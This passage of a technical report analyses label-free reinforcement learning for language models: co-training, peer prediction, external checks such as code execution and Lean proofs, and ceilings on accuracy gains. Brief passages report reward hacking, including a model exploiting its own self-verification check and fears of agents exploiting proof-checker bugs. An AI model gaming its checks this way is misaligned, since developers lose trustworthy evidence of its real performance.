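### Gains from training together

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of language models on the harder problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. One pair was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the full version, called Co-RL+, one model in each pair also received reworded questions. The table gives average scores on the same seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks as before:

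| Model | Untrained | Best method using one model | Co-RL+ | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ improved the untrained models by 3.0 to 7.9 points. The best single-model method for each model scored only 0.8 to 2.0 points lower than Co-RL+, so most of the gain did not require a partner. That method was majority voting for the two smaller models, an entropy reward for Qwen2.5-7B, and the slow copy from Co-rewarding for Llama-3.1-8B.

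Co-RL+ also beat training on true answers for all four models, but this is weak evidence that training with a partner model is better. Plain majority voting also did slightly better than true answers on Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that the true-answer runs could have been improved. AMC has only 83 questions and GPQA-Diamond 198, so their scores are noisy. On mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-7B did about one point better with true answers.

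The clearest advantage of joint training was stability. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 after joint training than after training on their own votes. Plain voting had collapsed on Qwen and steadily declined on Llama. But the joint runs lasted fewer than 200 steps, since they made two passes over MATH, which contains 12,500 problems in total, at 128 problems per step. The most stable voting run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, and nobody has reported a Co-RL run of that length.

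The main language-model results also come from one training set and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of vision-language models on two other data sets. These pairs improved by 1.6 to 4.4 points and beat majority voting in six of eight comparisons.

### Does disagreement explain the gains?

If Co-RL works because partners make different mistakes, more varied partners should help more. Yang and colleagues first measured how often exactly one of two untrained models solved a problem when each had one attempt. This happened on 29% to 31% of problems for the two pairs in the main experiments. When the same model made both attempts, exactly one succeeded on 19% to 25% of problems. Much of the disagreement between families would therefore also appear between two runs of one model.

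The extra disagreement also helps one model more than the other. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B solved about 65% of the problems in one attempt, and that at least one of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.4%. By those figures, Llama alone solved about 6% of the problems and Qwen alone solved about 23%. The stronger model can usually learn less from the weaker one's attempts.

They then compared three versions of joint training. By construction, a model that trains on its own votes agrees with its pseudo-labels' source 100% of the time. These were the average rates at which the partners' majority answers agreed at the end of training:

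| Partner | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| Same family | 79.8% |
| Different family | 68.4% |
| Different family, with one model on reworded questions | 60.4% |

Average accuracy rose at each step down this table. Across twelve results from three versions, lower agreement went with larger gains over majority voting, with a correlation of 0.88. This fits the theory, but the results come from only four models, and two models that train as a pair share one agreement rate. Each version also changed more than the amount of disagreement. Rewording adds variety to the training questions, and in Co-rewarding that variety accounted for more than half of rewording's benefit. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than any of those in training, wrote the rewordings, so Co-RL+ had some outside help, though no outside answers.

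Training with a partner from the same model family improved on majority voting, even when the partner was a second copy of the same model. The theorem doesn't explain this. Perhaps random sampling makes the two copies diverge, so a recurring error takes longer to develop in both.

Joint training costs twice as much as training one model, so Yang and colleagues also trained both models in each pair separately on their own votes. At test time, every system voted over eight attempts per question, with four from each model for a combined vote. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

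| | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both, combined vote | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both, combined vote | 69.7 | 72.3 |

The extra computation therefore does not explain the gains. The weaker model in each pair gained more, as we would expect if it mostly learned from the stronger one. However, Llama-3.2-3B's ten-point gain on GSM8K is suspicious, because after separate training the model scored only 65.7% with eight votes, compared with 77.9% for the corresponding method in the main results. It gained 2.8 and 6.0 points on the other two benchmarks.

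Strong models can also learn from weaker ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% on the seven benchmarks after training on its own votes and 55.8% with Qwen2.5-3B as its teacher. It reached 57.4% when the two trained each other, and 58.2% when Llama-3.1-8B replaced the smaller Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-3B before training (44.7% to 42.1%), so the last improvement may come partly from a better partner and not only from a different model family.

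The same difficulty affects work on cross-model entropy, which rewards a response when a separate, frozen model assigns its wording a high probability. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to follow open-ended instructions. AI judges preferred its responses to the untrained model's 63% of the time when it had scored its own responses during training, and 70% when a larger Gemma model had scored them. With a scorer that had random weights, the figure was still 55.8%. The Gemma model's advantage could come from its separate training, its greater ability, or both.

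### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has three models answer a question in random order, with each model shown any earlier answers. The last response serves as the group's answer, and the order changes after each pass through the data.

The method then measures how much each earlier response helps predict the group's answer. If $y_i$ is the response of model $i$ to question $x$, and $y_N$ is the last response, the score is

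$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability according to model $i$. The score is positive if model $i$ finds the group's answer more likely after reading its own response. Each earlier model then trains on its own response, with a weight of

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/3}}$$

A response with a score of 6 gets a weight of 0.12, and one with a score of −3 gets 0.73. The last model trains on the group's answer with full weight.

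Feng and colleagues say that a model should change more when its response fits the group's answer poorly. But the published formula trains each earlier model to imitate its own response, so in this example it reinforces a poorly fitting response about six times as strongly as a better-fitting one. The weighting alone does not push the model toward the group's answer. Some of the benefit may instead come from practice at answering after reading other models' attempts.

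They tested the method on three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The averages across the three were as follows:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on own majority votes | Peer-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 15.6 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500, numeric answers | 26.0 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 64.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Training used the benchmarks' own questions without the answers, so these results don't show that the models improved on new questions. Gains also leveled off, with Qwen reaching 35.2% on the MATH-500 questions after three passes and ending at 33.8% after five.

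One part of the experiment supports using separate models. Before training, Feng and colleagues had each model pick the best of several responses written by another model or by itself. In most cases, the model that chose best had not written the responses. After training, the largest improvements available from such choices had shrunk by 26% to 40%, which probably helps explain the leveling off.

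The mathematical model predicts that every model eventually reaches 100% accuracy, because it assumes that the group's ability to judge answers keeps improving as long as at least one model has some ability. It has no term for a mistake that all the models share.

When models answer in turn, later models are more likely to repeat an earlier model's mistake. If the first model outputs the false claim that a 10% cut and a 10% rise cancel, the others receive that claim before they answer. They may correct it, but if they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately. Co-RL avoids this because its models attempt each question separately.

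### Shared text and shared teachers

Separately trained models can still learn the same mistake from the same source. Most large models train on much of the public internet, and some also train on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. *Residual-as-Teacher (2026)* explains why a student model trained to match a biased teacher keeps the teacher's errors even with plenty of training data. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say (2026)* reports that distilled vision-language models inherited their teachers' biases and failure modes.

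Later training may not remove this inheritance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity (2026)* examined twelve models that other developers had made by further training Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On both sets of test questions, the responses of all twelve still measurably resembled R1's. The paper tested whether responses were similar, not whether the models made similar errors, but the result suggests that a model's family name is a poor guide to which models it learned from. A Qwen model and a Llama model that had both learned from R1 would count as a cross-family pair despite having the same teacher.

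According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction (2026)*, some of the models used in these experiments were derived from or trained on larger ones. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models by cutting down Llama-3.1 models and then distilling them, and Google trained Gemma-2 2B on a larger model's predictions. The two small Llama models therefore have related origins, though nothing here connects Llama to Gemma or Qwen. Feng and colleagues paired those two Llama models in a control experiment, and both improved, so their method evidently does not need models with separate origins.

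Models with shared ancestry can still differ in some respects. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested whether distillation explained a common pattern in how small models internally represent true and false statements. Two models trained without a teacher fitted the pattern better than either Llama model, so the hypothesis failed. The test covered only this property and did not measure shared mistakes.

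Overlapping training text is harder to study because developers rarely publish their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible explanations, but the correlations don't measure how much each contributes.

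In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the value of separate training for stronger models. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the reduction in correlation came from using a different model, and choosing one from another family added little. Results also vary widely between pairs. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models and found that the share of false claims both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on the developers' names.

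The remaining shared errors depend heavily on the subject. Liu had four models from different families answer each question once. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. On some GPQA-Diamond questions, every model applied the same textbook convention where it did not fit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual unit. In Co-RL, all four would reward one another for the resulting wrong answer.

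Joint training also reduces the differences between the partners. Each update makes a model more likely to give its partner's answers, which is a form of distillation in both directions. Wang and Zhou's theory of co-training predicts that disagreement shrinks in this way. In Co-RL, partners from different families still disagreed on about a third of the questions at the end of training. We don't know in how many of those cases one model had a correct answer that the other could learn.

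## Checks that do not depend on the model's judgement

Two models from different families can share a mistake because they learned from the same text. A compiler can't pick up mistakes this way because it applies the fixed rules of a programming language, which don't change when a model is trained. A compiler may have bugs, but they are unrelated to the model's misconceptions, so they are unlikely to hide the model's mistakes unless training teaches the model to exploit them.

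He et al. count training with external checks as unsupervised because no person has to supply the answers. This report does not call it label-free, because the reward comes from outside the models. The outside evidence can come from running code, checking a proof, doing an experiment, or using text that somebody has already written.

### Running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve programming problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, some of them hidden. Python checks each solution.

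Suppose the program takes a price, subtracts a tenth of it, and then adds a tenth of the reduced price. For an input of 200, Python returns 198. A model that predicts 200, as if the two changes cancelled, receives a penalty even if all its attempts agree.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The mean of the two averages rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

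Ordinary training would also have produced some of this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues applied Absolute Zero to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 55.2 in coding and 38.4 in mathematics. The developer's instruction-tuned version scored 56.3 and 37.0. Absolute Zero therefore roughly matched conventional training without using any collected problems.

### Can a model do the program's job?

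He et al. tested whether a model could do this kind of checking itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 3 × 7 + 25. Checking this expression takes two steps of arithmetic, although finding it may take many tries.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression used each number exactly once and equaled the target. The reward depended on the model's own true-or-false answer. For comparison, they trained the models with an entropy reward and with correct verdicts from a program.

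Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward. The self-computed rewards became less reliable around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own check. The rewards then recovered and stayed correct more than half the time, and true accuracy kept rising. That is a low standard, because a judge that accepts every answer is right half the time if half the answers are right.

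The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, a detailed one that told it not to look for a new solution. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both. Its accuracy started above 60%, already higher than the base model's final accuracy, and ended above 80%.

He et al. present this as a case study of external rewards, but the model judges its own answers, so the method still depends on the generation-verification gap described earlier. That gap is unusually large in Countdown, where a few lines of code could check answers perfectly. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about questions that no program can check.

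### Formal proof

A proof can establish a claim about all inputs, which running a program on a few of them can't do. In Lean, both the statement and its proof are code, and a small component called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A model that treats the converse of Fermat's theorem as true could produce a persuasive argument in English that the earlier curve, $x^4-4x^3$, has a maximum or minimum at $x=0$. But a sound kernel would reject every attempt at a formal proof, since the claim is false.

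Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system trained on this kind of feedback. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each and trained on those Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems. In the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

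AlphaProof's training can tolerate bad translations. If a translation changes the problem, a proof of the changed version is still valid mathematics, and if the changed version is false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it. The mistake wastes effort but doesn't teach AlphaProof a false rule. In the contest, a bad translation could have led to a proof of the wrong statement, and people translated those problems by hand.

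### Formally checked mathematics in 2026

Two years later, models were proving research-level results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers cover 372 of about 4,000 open problems given to the model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

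Formal checking has also become much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalizing an earlier 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would have taken about 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November.

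OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning on ten results. The announcement doesn't say how OpenAI trained the model. Training could have used Lean, human answers, majority votes or a mixture, so the results aren't evidence for label-free training. They do show how much models have improved in a field where others can check an answer without knowing how the model learned to find it.

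The check is software and can have bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers, and some people feared that an AI agent would exploit a flaw instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

The standard defence against bugs in a proof checker is to run the proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two checkers designed to reduce the risk of a shared bug. The first, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent, so any remaining bug is most likely in the software that compiles and runs it. The second, con-ron, uses the same method but is written in another language with a different compiler, so the two are unlikely to fail together.

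### Predicting existing text

Text that people have already written provides another check. We can hide the next part of a document, let the model reason about what comes next, and reward a correct prediction. He and colleagues list several such methods. Some reward correct predictions of the next word or a longer passage, and one rewards reasoning by how much it improves the prediction. A model can't get much reward by always answering 0, because few documents continue that way.

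The hidden text is fixed, but it isn't always true. If many web pages claim that a 10% cut and a 10% rise cancel out, a model earns reward for predicting that claim. The model may have learned the misconception from similar pages, so this check can repeat the model's mistakes in a way that a compiler can't. The check can also penalize a true sentence because the author didn't write it.

He et al. also include methods that reward a model for reconstructing the original text from its own output. These methods resemble the earlier test of working backwards and have the same weakness.

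### Experiments in the world

Running code and checking proofs reveal what a program or a set of axioms already implies. An experiment can provide information that is in neither the model nor any document. For example, we can find out whether a new alloy cracks at −40°C by cooling a sample and bending it.

Experiments are usually slower and more expensive than running a program, and their results are noisy. Simulators, which He and colleagues include among the external checks, are cheaper, but they contain only the physics that their builders put in. If the builders left out the effect that makes the alloy brittle, the simulation will show that the alloy is safe, regardless of the model's judgement. In AI research the experiment can be another training run, which a computer can carry out and measure without a laboratory.

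### When the model writes the tests

The result of an external check can be independent of the model, but the model often chooses what to check. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, missing the rule that a century year must be divisible by 400. It writes a program to identify leap years, along with three tests. The tests label 2023 as an ordinary year, 2024 as a leap year and, wrongly, 1900 as a leap year. Python runs the program correctly, and every test passes because the program and the tests contain the same mistake.

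Absolute Zero avoids wrong expected answers because Python calculates the output, but the model still writes its own practice problems. Its reward for writing a problem is higher when fewer of its attempts solve it, but zero when all or none do. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and drops to zero if it is never solved. If a misconception makes every attempt fail, the model therefore gets no reward for writing problems that expose it, even though Python would correct its answers.

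The choice of experiment matters in the same way. A model that believes heavy objects always fall faster could suggest dropping a hammer and a feather. The hammer would land first, as the model predicted, but because air resistance slows the feather, so even an accurate measurement would not expose the mistake. Dropping a steel ball and a wooden ball of the same size from table height would expose it, since they land almost together.

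### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A correct formal version of the earlier problem about the $200 price is

$$200 \times 0.9 \times 1.1 = 198$$

A model that thinks the cut and the rise cancel might take both percentages of the original price and write

$$200 - 20 + 20 = 200$$

Lean will accept a proof of the second equation, because it is true. But the equation describes a different problem, in which the price rises by $20 instead of $18. If a training system treats this proof as confirmation, it will reward the wrong answer. Additional proof checkers won't help, since they will all correctly accept the same proof.

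Xena gives a more subtle example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, which makes the statement false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would accept a one-line disproof of this version, although mathematicians have proved the real theorem.

A Lean expert would notice this error quickly, but other statements are much harder to check. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met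 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

OpenAI's release has a simpler version of the problem. For about 38 of its 290 results with Lean code, the code omits the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. The 45% figure is the share of papers with some Lean code, so the share with a formally proved main theorem is lower. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that many of the results still needed such checks, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

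The obvious remedy is to have people write the tests or check the translation, as they did for AlphaProof in the contest. Another model could do this too, but it may make the same errors as the first.

### Questions that still lack a check

Some questions can be checked, but too slowly for the answer to be useful in training. We can find out whether a school reform raises adult earnings only after the pupils grow up. We also cannot run experiments that would endanger people. For questions about the past, the evidence may no longer exist.

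Other questions have no agreed test, such as whether an essay is insightful or how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Even in mathematics, Lean can verify a theorem but can't determine whether it is important or whether its definitions will be useful. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as raw research data and asks outside experts to organize groups to understand them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

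Many practical tasks can be only partly checked. A program can confirm that the figures in a business plan add up, but not that customers will want the product. Training on that check could improve the arithmetic without making the plan better.

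## Forecasting where a label-free run will stop

A developer with no external check can use agreement between views instead, and would benefit from knowing in advance how much accuracy this can add. The earlier theory gives a simple forecast of a run's ceiling, the accuracy at which it stops improving.

### Calculating a ceiling

Suppose every problem has two possible answers. By the sharpening theorem, a model that trains on its own votes ends up giving whichever answer it preferred at the start, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems on which it already preferred the right one. By the theorem behind Co-RL, two models that share no weights and label each other's problems end up at the right answer only if their probabilities of giving it sum to more than 1.

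The table applies both rules to 100 invented problems. The second and third columns give each model's chance of answering correctly before training, and the others show how the first model ends up.

| Problems | First model | Second model | Trained on own votes | Trained with second model | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Right | Right | Right |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Right | Right | Right |
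| 10 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 58% | 62.5% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

When the first model trains on its own votes, it gains 18 points on the 70 problems where its most common answer is right, loses 6 on the 20 where its most common answer is wrong, and stops at 70%. Training on true answers can reinforce the right answer wherever it sometimes appears, which raises accuracy to 90%. The last ten problems stay wrong even with true answers, because every attempt gets zero reward and GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts.

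The second model raises the first to 80%, because 0.3 and 0.75 sum to more than 1. But the second model would have reached 80% on its own votes too, so the pair ends no higher than its better member. As in the earlier Co-RL examples, both models can gain when each is strong where the other is weak. Here, though, the sum exceeds 1 by only 0.05. If the second model's chance on its ten good problems were 0.65 instead of 0.75, both models would end at 70%.

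We can't calculate these ceilings from the votes alone. A problem on which the right answer has a 30% chance can look like any other problem with a 70% majority, and the ten hopeless problems look like the easiest because every attempt agrees. For a single model, the ceiling is the accuracy of its majority answers before training, so a small audit can estimate it. If experts check the majority answers to 100 randomly chosen problems and find 70 right, the forecast is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 79%.

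### When practice on one problem helps with another

A real run's accuracy can fall far below this forecast if the run collapses, while the AIME 2024 runs described earlier ended well above it.

The forecast doesn't account for how training on one problem affects the model's answers to others, which He and colleagues tested. They picked six competition problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base was usually most confident in a wrong attempt, and trained the model on one at a time with its own confidence as the reward. Its most confident attempts at the six problems stayed mostly wrong, but it learned to correctly answer two other problems that it had never trained on and had initially gotten wrong.

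The two test problems were a favourable choice because the model had already learned to correct them in the earlier one-problem experiments, so its most confident attempts at them were usually right. The result shows that practice on a problem the model gets wrong can transfer to others, but not how often it does.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each DAPO problem and kept 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won the vote with more than 40% of the attempts. After 100 steps of majority-vote training on these, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, as the sharpening theorem predicts. But accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems rose, so the forecast failed on new problems. The small training set probably helped by preventing collapse, and some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format.

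### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also proposed a quick way to compare models before an expensive training run. They train each model on its own majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those based on the true answers. They call this the Model Collapse Step. They reason that a model collapses later if its confidence is a better guide to correctness.

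He et al. tested the Model Collapse Step on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They also measured how much each model gained on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with true answers. Models that collapsed later gained more. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares how many problems a model solves in 256 attempts with how many it solves in one. With settings that hasten collapse, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. They estimate that the seven short runs used 1.2 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 6.7 billion for the seven full ones.

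Seven models in two widely separated groups are weak evidence that the measure can rank similar models. The measure also needs an answer key, because its definition compares the rewards with true rewards, although He et al. list it as requiring no true answers. A developer without an answer key could perhaps watch for the sudden jump in agreement that accompanies collapse.

The measure predicts how much a model will gain from training with true answers, not the accuracy at which a label-free run will stop. The accuracy of the initial votes forecasts that final accuracy more directly.

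### New problems in every round

The calculation assumes a fixed set of problems. If each round brings new problems, training on earlier ones may change which answer leads on later ones, and the ceiling can move.

In the example, suppose practice on the 70 easier problems would raise the chance of a right answer on the next 20 from 0.3 to 0.55. If the model trains on the easier problems first, the right answer leads by the time it reaches the harder ones, and the ceiling rises from 70% to 90%. If it trains on all the problems together, votes on the harder ones favor wrong answers from the first step, and the result depends on whether practice on the easier problems raises accuracy on the harder ones faster than those votes lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen order can take a model beyond its base model's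 abilities.

Without labels, it is hard to put the problems in the right order. A developer who sorted the 100 problems by how strongly the attempts agreed would start with the ten that the model always gets wrong. Systems that write their own problems have a related difficulty. In R-Zero, as He and colleagues describe it, the proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, where a vote between two answers is no better than a coin toss.

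A steady supply of new problems doesn't prevent collapse either. The largest run by He and colleagues came close to providing one, since the model trained on most problems only once, and it still collapsed, as Ding's theory would predict. However, the problems weren't adjusted to the model as it trained, so a good curriculum might do better.

### What signal did Self-Rewriting use?

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese news site, reports a November 2026 result in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and improved for eight consecutive rounds. The result seems to show a model repeatedly raising the limit on its own performance.

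In the primary source, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights and let it write code that changed them. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit, but could not use ordinary training. They call the method self-rewriting.

The method uses labels. The model worked from graded answers to practice problems, and an attempt counted as correct only if it finished within a token limit and matched the reference answer. When the model selected an edit to keep, the system tested it on 256 reserved problems, again against reference answers. After receiving the result, the model either submitted the edit or withdrew.

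Nor did the eight sessions build on one another. Each started from the original weights, and in five of them the model withdrew. These are the results of the other three on 490 new problems, which the original model solved 57.2% of the time:

| Session | Accuracy | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | +0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 61.3% | +4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 8 | 63.8% | +6.6 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

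Fan and colleagues correctly write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the last. But three separate edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are real, and it is impressive that a model found them by examining itself. But they are separate improvements to the same starting model, and both relied on an answer key.

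### New ability or better use of old ability?

The edit from session 8 raised one setting by the same amount in 48 layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. A model that finishes more often scores higher, even if it has learned nothing new. Researchers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning works this way, even when the training uses true answers. If training only brings out what a model can already do, the starting model limits every run in the first table.

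*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with true answers or program tests against the same models before that training, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

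The original models reached some right answers through valid reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to 25 school problems that one original model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its original could also solve.

Distillation can take a model past the limit. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat the original model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation brings in information from another model, so a label-free partner with different strengths might also extend the limit.

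*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the right answer is dominant among a model's samples, but can make the model stop solving problems where the right answer is rare. This resembles the one-model ceiling above, even though the rewards come from true answers. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being right, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer, so training often has no success to reinforce.

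In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that Yue and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from the fall in pass@256. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

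Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. This is good evidence that the fall isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of new ability. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so training may have just made very rare successes less rare.

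Their remedy also needs an answer key. Without one, a problem with eight identical wrong answers looks solved, so a label-free run would leave it out.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked at single attempts instead, comparing 20 released models with the reasoning models they came from. Yang split each gain into finishing on time, being right more reliably, and solving problems the original could not. The last part, called reach, added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. After Yang resampled or read the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still counted as reach.

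Under tight token limits, the trained models improved mostly because they finished more of their answers. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, they scored 68% and the originals scored 44%, but with about 64,000 tokens the originals scored 80%. Where the originals already finished nearly all their answers, the gain came mainly from reliability. All 20 pairs started from models that could already reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds before that stage.

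Studies of models' internal activity give mixed evidence on whether training changes internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final choice of output but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The two results are compatible because most features the second paper tracked already existed and only grew stronger.

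On this evidence, the small open models in these studies improved mostly by using their existing abilities better, though they also extended those abilities somewhat. The studies don't establish a limit for longer training of much stronger models, such as those that were proving open conjectures by late 2026.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a model can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

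| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| True answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Majority voting gained 27.1 points, within two points of the gain from true answers, but random rewards achieved most of that gain too. Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, and true answers beat them by 7.7.

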